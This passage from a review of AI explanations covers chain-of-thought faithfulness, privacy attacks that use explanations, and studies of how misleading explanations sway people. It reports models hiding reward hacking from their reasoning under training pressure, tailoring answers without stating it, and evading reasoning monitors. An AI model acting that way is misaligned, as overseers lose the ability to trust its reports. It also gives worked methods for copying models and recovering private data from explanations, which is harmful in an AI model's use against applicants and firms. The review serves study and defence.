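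Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a working system may find such information in an email or customer record it retrieves with a software tool. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters. It gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning.

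Gema and colleagues counted a chain of thought as open only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user. They restricted the count to cases in which the same model took no firm position without the information. On all 15 models, the reasoning stated this intention less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the leaning. They then calculated how often a model tailored its answer without reporting it:

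unreported tailoring = share of answers that follow the leaning × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the intention)

If half the answers follow the leaning and the intention appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, unreported tailoring makes up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers. The rate of unreported tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for information from tools. The difference held for the five largest models, with 284 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

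When told to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, seven models showed a smaller difference and four showed a larger one. On the three Qwen 3.5 models, the difference shrank mainly because unreported tailoring increased for information in the user's message. A bank therefore could not rely on asking the model to be more open. The criterion is strict, since a text can mention the user's politics repeatedly and still fail it. A second judge gave every model a higher rate of stated intentions but reproduced the main findings.

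Both studies tested open models, so neither measures how faithful the strongest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during one of its training runs (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

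Cheng (2026), in the thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared in the text. Over the same period, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned shortcuts rising from roughly 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. The suspicious words therefore disappeared much faster than the openly reported shortcuts. Someone who tracked the run by searching for those words would have concluded that the model was improving when its behaviour was getting worse.

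In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the text, rather than longer training, caused the decline. But this was one small run, and word counts and typical features of solutions are only indirect measures of the shortcuts.

The mechanism resembles the fine-tuning attacks on heatmaps, where someone wanted predictions and explanations to diverge and the loss had a separate part for each. Nobody wanted that here, but the reward had the same structure. A model can reduce a penalty on its text either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and if shortcuts still earn reward on the task, writing about them less lets it keep that reward. Google gives this example as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier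 experiment by Baker and colleagues with the same outcome, in which models rewarded for innocuous-looking reasoning learned to produce it while continuing to misbehave.

Training that never targets a model's written reasoning can also make it less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. When Anthropic's researchers trained models in settings where hints earned reward, the models increasingly used the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions an experiment by the AI Security Institute in which KL penalties, which discourage a model from drifting from its earlier outputs, caused unfaithful reasoning. This may be because the penalty preserves how the model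 writes while the reward changes what it does.

However, training a model to reason at length may well make its text more informative. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, did so only 7% of the time. But the results are much worse when the training also rewards the text for looking good, which would include looking faithful. Zaman and Srivastava warn that if hint tests become the standard, developers may train models to mention hints without making the rest of the reasoning any more accurate.

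### Do hint tests understate faithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava object more fundamentally that the tests treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They argue that any summary of a computation spread over a whole network has to leave things out. A test that calls an explanation unfaithful because it omits a cause doesn't check whether the stated reasons were real.

They first repeated the standard test on three small models, using questions that take several steps to answer, and it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same chains. In one, they replaced the entire chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked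 whether its answer changed when it wrote no chain of thought. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

These tests show that the text often affects the answer, but not that it includes what changed the answer. The second test is also lenient, because one effective step is enough to pass. In the loan example, the manager's opinion may have led the model to write about debt, and that passage may then have led to the refusal. A tester could check this by giving the model the original file, without the manager's line, together with the reasoning it wrote after seeing that line. If the model still recommends refusal, the opinion acted through the text. The stated reason would then be a real cause of the refusal, but the applicant would still not learn why a debt of 10 had become a problem. Zaman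 and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to separate effects through the chain of thought from direct effects on the answer, and found that unmentioned hints do act partly through the chain of thought.

*Thought Branches* (2025) lists other ways a hint could influence a model's answer without being mentioned. The hint might lead the model to reason in a way it would reject as flawed if it had not seen the hint, or it might slightly bias many sentences. A reader might notice the flawed reasoning but is very unlikely to notice the slight bias.

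Zaman and Srivastava also tried sampling more than one chain. They generated 128 for each question, kept the n that switched to the hinted answer, and counted the c that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For hints attributed to a professor, this reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for one model and stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made almost no difference.

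They read the rise as a sign that the single chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But the measure is generous, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This is a useful way for an auditor to find hidden influences, since an auditor can generate and read all 16 chains, but an applicant receives only one letter.

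Another argument for trusting chains of thought is that a model cannot do some tasks without writing out the steps. The bank's model, for example, may be unable to add up a dozen monthly repayments and compare the total with income in the calculation for a single token. The subtotals it writes are then part of the computation, and a false account would tend to produce a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes that the difficulty of the task affects how much the answer depends on the chain of thought. It tests this by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether the rest follows from it. If changing a subtotal from 900 to 1,900 dollars makes the bank's model refuse the loan, the model used the subtotal.

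However, a model may need to write before it answers without needing the content of what it writes. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models, particularly after suitable training, solved problems they had previously failed once they could produce meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering. Models trained on corrupted reasoning steps have also performed about as well as models trained on correct ones. Extra tokens let a model do more computation, whatever their content. The argument from difficulty also applies only to the steps that the task requires. A model that has to write down the repayments can still omit that the manager's opinion affected its judgement of the total.

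A chain of thought can be informative even when it is incomplete. Barez and colleagues, despite their title, recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and they accept evidence that the text can reveal reward hacking in realistic training. How much the text adds depends on what the monitor is looking for. Gema and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score transcripts for signs that the answer was tailored to the user. When it could see the reasoning, it had a 0.71 to 0.73 chance of scoring a tailored transcript above an untailored one, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The reasoning contributed only 0.01 to 0.02 of that for information in the user's message, and made no detectable difference for information from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. At least for this kind of influence,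 most of what the monitors could detect was detectable from the answers alone.

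## What explanations reveal about models and people

An explanation that accurately reflects a model also gives outsiders information they can use to copy the model (model extraction), to find out whether somebody's record was in the training data (membership inference), or to reconstruct the private details in a file (model inversion). *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a "systematization of knowledge", compares 25 studies of such attacks. Thirteen cover extraction, nine membership inference and four model inversion, with one study counted under both extraction and membership inference. A bank may have a legal duty to explain its refusals, so it can't always avoid the risk by withholding explanations.

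### Copying the model

Suppose a competitor wants the bank's loan model and knows only that it has the form

f(x) = c + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt

If the bank returns only scores, the competitor needs three of them to solve for the three unknowns. If the bank also returns the gradient, one application is enough, because the gradient is (w₁, w₂) = (0.01, −0.02) for every applicant. If an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 0.3, then c = 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.2. Returning gradient × input instead would not protect the bank, because the competitor knows the input and can divide by it.

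Many classifiers pass the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p. The gradient is then p(1 − p)w, and the competitor can recover w by dividing by p(1 − p). Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) note in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that, for such a model with 784 input pixels, one query returning the prediction and gradient can replace 784 queries returning only the prediction.

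Gradients can also provably reveal the weights of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The gradient of such a network stays constant until the input crosses a point where one of the units switches on or off, and the size of the jump reveals that unit's weights. An attacker who searches along a line for these jumps can recover the units one by one. If the units' weights are linearly independent, the number of queries grows roughly with the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

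For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. With a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when it received only predictions. Gradients help partly because each one contains a number for every pixel. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad barely affected the copy. On two larger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. They helped very little when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

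Counterfactuals reveal where a model's decision changes. The refused applicant in the loan example could have received two of them, an income of 60 with the same debt or a debt of 5 with the same income. Both lie on the boundary between refusal and approval. If the competitor knows that this boundary is a straight line, one letter containing both counterfactuals is enough to work out that the bank lends when income minus twice the debt is at least 30, and so to predict every decision.

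Real models have more complicated boundaries, so Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, 2020) trained neural networks to copy them, using the files they submitted and the counterfactuals they got back. The table shows how often the copies made the same decision as the original.

| Dataset | Copy from 1,000 queries with one counterfactual each | Copy from decisions alone | Queries for the decisions-only copy |
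|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 94–95% | 81% | 8,059 |
| COMPAS | 92–94% | 71–85% | 1,192 |
| Taiwanese credit-card defaults | 98–99% | 89% | 4,948 |

The comparison probably exaggerates what counterfactuals add. The copies made from decisions alone were 76% accurate on Adult Income and 78% on the credit-card data, about what a model would score by giving everyone the more common answer. A competent attacker with thousands of decisions could surely do better. The high fidelity with counterfactuals is still impressive, and it didn't depend on knowing the original network's architecture. Knowing the data mattered more. On Adult Income, attackers who didn't know what real files looked like, and so submitted random ones, reached only 84% to 86%.

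Oksuz and colleagues describe later work in which Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals. A good copy also gives an attacker a model whose gradients they can calculate. Most of the attacks on inputs require those gradients, although an input altered using the copy must also fool the original model.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership in a dataset can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with diabetes, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

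Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used the spread of an explanation's scores, Σ(vᵢ − mean)², to try to infer whether a person was in the training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so the output is fairly flat around them and their gradient scores are small. Suppose one person's scores are 0.1 and −0.1, a spread of 0.02, and another's are 0.5 and −0.5, a spread of 0.5. An attacker with a threshold of 0.1 would guess that only the first person was in the training data. The bank's linear model would not leak anything this way, because its gradient is the same for everyone.

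The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. Both models had overfitted badly. The hospital model was 98% accurate on its training data and 52% on new data. On Adult Income and a dataset of diabetic patients, where the models were nearly as accurate on new data as on their training data, the attack did no better than guessing. It also failed on photographs, even though those models had overfitted, because the spread of the gradient varied too much from one image to the next.

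Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad explanations also did no better than guessing. But to save time, the researchers tested LIME on models trained on only 1,000 records. In that setting, the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data, so only the hospital data suggest that LIME is safer than gradients.

An obvious signal of whether a person was in the training data is the distance between their file and their counterfactual. If training pushes the decision boundary away from training examples, people in the training data should need larger changes. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with attackers who see one counterfactual per person. In the stronger version, the attacker trains several models on similar data, finds the person's counterfactual for each, and checks whether the real distance is unusual compared with the distances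 from those models. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) builds similar tests from the spread and size of feature attributions.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk because an attack that identifies 1% of members with near certainty and guesses about the rest would look harmless. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also report the true-positive rate, the share of members identified, when the attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members; random guessing would also identify 1% of members.

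| Dataset | Gradient-based search | Random search | Search with a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1.35% | 3.72% | 5.13% |
| Adult Income | 1.58% | 0.95% | 1.34% |
| Diabetic patients | 1.13% | 1.59% | No counterfactuals found |

Most of these results are close to guessing. How serious the 5.13% is depends on how many of the people the attacker suspects are members. If half are, about 84% of the people the attack flags are members, but if only one in a hundred is, that share falls to about 5%. The attack also had to reverse its usual rule in this case and treat unusually *short* distances as the sign of membership. The researchers suggest that this is because the generative model produces counterfactuals close to its training examples. That is plausible, but a real attacker would have to know in advance whether short or long distances indicate membership.

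### Measuring what the explanation adds

A successful attack doesn't show that the explanation caused the leak, because the attacker may have learned just as much from the predictions. Oksuz and colleagues propose a simple rule:

leakage from the explanation = attack's success with it − attack's success without it

Everything else has to stay the same, including the attacker's other knowledge and the number of queries. For attacks measured by their error, the sign is reversed.

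An attack by Liu and colleagues uses a heatmap to decide which pixels to alter, then measures how fast the model's confidence falls. On photographs, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training-set members while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members, at least 22 times the rate for guessing. But a version that chose pixels without any explanation also did much better than older attacks, so the new procedure accounts for much of the improvement. Shokri and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the model's loss on each record. By contrast, in an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues on brain recordings, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

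### Reconstructing a private file

An explanation can also reveal private data about the person it describes, whether or not the model was trained on their record. Suppose an applicant posts their SHAP report online without their actual income and debt, and the report scores income at −0.2 and debt at −0.1. An attacker has already submitted applications with incomes of $50,000 and $70,000 and received income scores of −0.1 and +0.1. The score therefore rises by 0.01 per thousand dollars and is zero at $60,000, so the applicant's −0.2 means an income of $40,000. The same method gives a debt of $15,000.

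Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, extended this idea to neural networks, tree ensembles and support-vector machines. They used explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM on models they had trained themselves. In one attack, an attacker who has records similar to the target's submits them, collects their Shapley scores, and trains a small neural network to predict the features from the scores. With all features scaled from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.1 after only 100 queries.

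The other attacker has no data and submits random files. For each feature, this attacker finds at least 30 files whose scores are closest to the target's and guesses the average of their values, or makes no guess if those values are too far apart. With 100 queries, the attacker recovered between 28% and 95% of the feature values, depending on the dataset and model, with an average error of about 0.14.

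On Adult Income, the attacker with similar records had an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.193 for values drawn at random from the data. The attack would also beat the stronger baseline of always guessing each feature's median, because that baseline's error must be at least half that of random draws, or about 0.097. Against LIME, the attack's error was 0.188, hardly better than random draws.

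Explanations leak the most information about the features that matter most to the decision. In the credit-card data, the error in recovering a feature's value was 0.06 for one strongly correlated with the model's output and 0.28 for one almost uncorrelated with it. Software estimates Shapley values by sampling, and the sampling noise can obscure the information about an unimportant feature's value.

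Luo and colleagues later withdrew a theorem they had used to motivate the attack, because its proof contained an error. They now rely on the observation that no two records in their experiments had the same scores. The error does not affect the attacks or their results.

An explanation can reveal a sensitive attribute even when the model never received it. Oksuz and colleagues report that Duddu and Boutet inferred race and sex from such explanations, which was possible because other features were correlated with them.

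### Why no defence works everywhere

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways of obtaining an explanation, each of which calls for different protection.

| How the attacker gets the explanation | In the loan example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The system returns it | A competitor applies and reads the reply | Less detailed or noisier explanations, limits on queries |
| The attacker computes it | A competitor fits a surrogate to the bank's decisions | Protecting the predictions as well |
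| Somebody else's explanation gets out | An applicant posts a report, or an intruder steals it | Access controls, encryption, early deletion |
| The attacker has inside access | An employee calculates which training records influenced a score | Restricting access to the model and training data |
| The owner publishes a surrogate for the whole model | The bank releases a decision tree that imitates its model | Testing for leaks before publication |

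Their conclusion that no defence is uniformly effective follows partly from this variety. Turning off explanations doesn't stop a competitor from computing them, and limiting queries doesn't protect a report that has already leaked. Query limits are weak even against copying because, as Aïvodji and colleagues point out, a few hundred requests can look like ordinary use and an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

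Differential privacy gives the strongest guarantee for training data. It adds randomness so that including or excluding one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the procedure for generating counterfactuals satisfies this condition, no membership attack can have a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on members and non-members) above

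1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε))/2

With ε = 0.1 the limit is 55%, but with ε = 1 it is 82%, which may be too weak to be reassuring. Stronger privacy usually makes the model less accurate, and it may move the decision boundary so that refused applicants have to make larger changes.

This guarantee doesn't cover the file being explained. Luo and colleagues argue that differential privacy can't usefully protect that file, because any two applicants would have to receive almost indistinguishable explanations. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, often reduces leaks about training data, but it made their attacks more accurate because it smoothed the model. Rounding each score to one of 5, 10 or 20 values hindered the attacker without data but hardly affected the one with similar records. Releasing only the most important scores hides the other features, but the features still exposed are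 the easiest to recover.

Some defences work against the attack they were designed for. Oksuz and colleagues cite the DeepLeak study, in which clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. But in another study, small changes to heatmaps lowered the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point. A bank that wants to prevent both membership leakage and model copying would have to test its defence against each.

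### More detail for applicants and for attackers

Several counterfactuals are more useful to an applicant than one, but in Aïvodji and colleagues' experiments they also let an attacker make a better copy of the model. The bank can't easily give the extra counterfactuals only to honest people. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) observe in *SoK*, a survey of explanations in computer security, that users and attackers interact with explanations in similar ways but with opposite intentions.

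A more detailed explanation doesn't always leak more, because an attacker needs particular information. But an explanation that leaks less may also be less faithful. Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME and SmoothGrad resisted their attacks because they query the model on unrealistic inputs. They argue that if a model has memorised its training data, a good explanation should reflect that.

The conflict also depends on whose information is at risk. Keeping the model secret protects the bank, hiding whose data trained it protects past customers, and securing reports protects applicants. A bank that withholds a counterfactual citing privacy may mainly be protecting its model, because there is strong evidence that counterfactuals help people copy models, while attempts to use them to identify whose data was in the training set mostly did little better than guessing. Sending a SHAP report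 to the applicant it describes doesn't expose their file to anyone new, but passing it to a contractor or publishing it can.

The conflict is hardest to resolve when the explanation consists of training records, such as the past cases that most influenced a decision. An attacker doesn't need to infer whether a record was in the training set, because the explanation shows it. Shokri and colleagues could recover almost an entire training set this way when the data had many features. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so people from minorities were especially likely to be exposed. Withholding those records would protect them, but the researchers warn that minorities might then receive worse explanations.

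## What misleading explanations do to human judgement

Misleading explanations do harm mostly through the people who act on them. Researchers measure how people respond by asking whether they trust the model (stated trust) and by recording how often they follow its recommendations (agreement) and how often their final decisions are right (accuracy).

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

An explanation can change one of these without improving the others. Suppose the bank's model is right about 60 of 100 applications, and a loan officer makes the final decisions. Without explanations, she follows 45 of the 60 correct recommendations and 25 of the 40 wrong ones, so she is right 45 + 15 = 60 times. With explanations, she follows 54 of the correct ones and 34 of the wrong ones, so she is right 54 + 6 = 60 times. Her agreement has risen from 70% to 88%, but her decisions are no better. In general,

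accuracy = a × (share of correct recommendations followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong recommendations corrected)

where a is the model's accuracy. Anything that makes people follow a model more often will improve their decisions if the model is nearly always right, even if it makes them worse at noticing errors. Appropriate reliance requires both shares to be high.

Explanations can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. GPT-4's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from earlier research that explanations have varying effects on perceptions and behaviour, which can even run counter to objective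 performance.

### Leaving race out of the explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied stated trust. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model out of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

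They also wrote three explanations, each a simpler set of rules that matched the model's decisions in 97% to 99% of cases. Like the fairwashing surrogates, these rules could leave out race because other features carry much of the same information. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one explanation, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
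|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| An explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| An explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 70% is hard to attribute to chance. The students' reasons also show that they looked mainly for race and gender. Nothing they saw could have revealed that the model used either, so they weren't being careless. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect.

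Another six students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but it makes sense that the tool helped, because it let them ask about what the fixed explanations left out. The study didn't measure whether students would have followed the model in actual bail cases.

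### Reversed labels and invented reasons

*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) measured agreement. A neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and Grad-CAM highlighted the words that supported the label. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the wrong answer. They recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each person 25 reviews. After removing people who spent less than five seconds per question or always gave the same answer, they had 140 participants and 3,500 answers.

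Participants rated their agreement that the label was correct on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.74 for the original labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny. The network was 87% accurate, so a reader who judged every review correctly and always chose 1 or 5 would have averaged about 4.5 for the original labels and 1.5 for the reversed ones.

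Schneider and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations can fool people, although a crowd can collectively detect them. But every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the highlighted words from that of the label. Participants could have checked each label by reading the review, but many probably didn't read closely, which would produce the same result even if the explanations persuaded no one.

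A later experiment did separate the two effects. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. The label was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", and others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3.

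The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) estimates that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The reasons therefore increased both effects by over 40%, but most of the total change in belief came from the verdict.

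Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. For example, someone who first rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation gave a reason that, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. Scoring higher on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so the results show what a deceiver who edits the output could achieve, rather than the effect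 of a typical mistake.

Such material is hard to check, even for researchers. The preprint also covered trivia, and one of its illustrations treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true. It labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

Newer language models can also argue people into false beliefs in conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory. That instruction would help against careless operators, but a dishonest operator can leave it out.

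### Clinicians and a biased model

The best evidence on professionals comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

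| Help from AI | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is still possible, but even 7.2 points would be less than two thirds of the loss.

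In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' university, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were not forged to hide this bias. The model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, but seeing this evidence rarely helped the clinicians enough.

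The law students, by contrast, recognised a biased model at once when its rules mentioned race. Unlike a rule about race, which needs no interpretation, a bright patch over a bone could mean several things. A clinician has to know that the patch shows what influenced the model, notice that bone density is little evidence of pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is unreliable. Even a faithful explanation can fail if the clinician misses any of these steps.

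### Fluent reasons and percentages

A model can also report its confidence instead of giving reasons. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two approaches on RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They assigned 100 university students to five conditions, four of which included AI help. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI, when present, was right on six of them.

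When the AI was wrong, students who read fluent explanations from a language model rejected its answer and picked the correct one 16.2% of the time (13 of 80 opportunities). Students who saw the AI's probability for each option did so 37.5% of the time (30 of 80). Each condition had 20 students, who each faced four AI errors.

However, the differences in recovery across the four AI conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The answers also came from different AI systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the explanation condition and a specialised puzzle-solving network in the probability condition, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The result justifies testing probabilities further, but it doesn't establish that they work better than explanations.

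An earlier experiment showed 27 students the AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

The results were very different for questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Another 80 students each answered ten questions, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, again got six right.

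| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers followed | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students use its correct answers and catch its mistakes. Students exceeded the AI's 60% accuracy only in this condition, and they still missed more than half of its errors. The advantage in accuracy was statistically significant. The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one of them may be a copying error.

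Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a verbal argument directly with a verbal question, but have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. This can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations were also verbal and helped much less. The probabilities were likely unhelpful because ChatGPT-5 was often almost certain of its wrong answers. The two experiments also used different models and explanations, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

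### When explanations help

Explanations have improved professionals' work when they pointed to something the person could inspect. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) with workers in a Siemens factory, who had about ten seconds per image to find defective circuit boards. Everyone saw a quality score from an AI system, and some also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The heatmaps improved the workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points, and that of radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays by 4.7 points.

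A heatmap is useful even if it doesn't reflect the network's real reason for flagging a spot, because a worker can look there and see whether a component is missing. But the AI for the circuit boards had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so workers would also have done better by following it more closely. The overall gain alone doesn't show that heatmaps helped them catch its errors. The problem is worse in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which tested only correct advice.

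Heatmaps do not help every expert. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the clinical research, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

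*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied readers who could not check the answer. Each of 125 high-school graduates judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of them right, to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The table shows the share of wrong answers they accepted, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

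| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's chain of thought | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures are less damning than their description of chains of thought as persuasive but not informative. Seeing the chain of thought raised participants' acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2, and those who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw no explanation.

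Giving arguments both for and against an answer was the only format that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, from 53% to 47%. However, each condition had 25 people and about 100 wrong answers, so the drop amounts to roughly six answers. Giving only an argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers the most, and a bank defending its decisions would prefer to give this kind of explanation.

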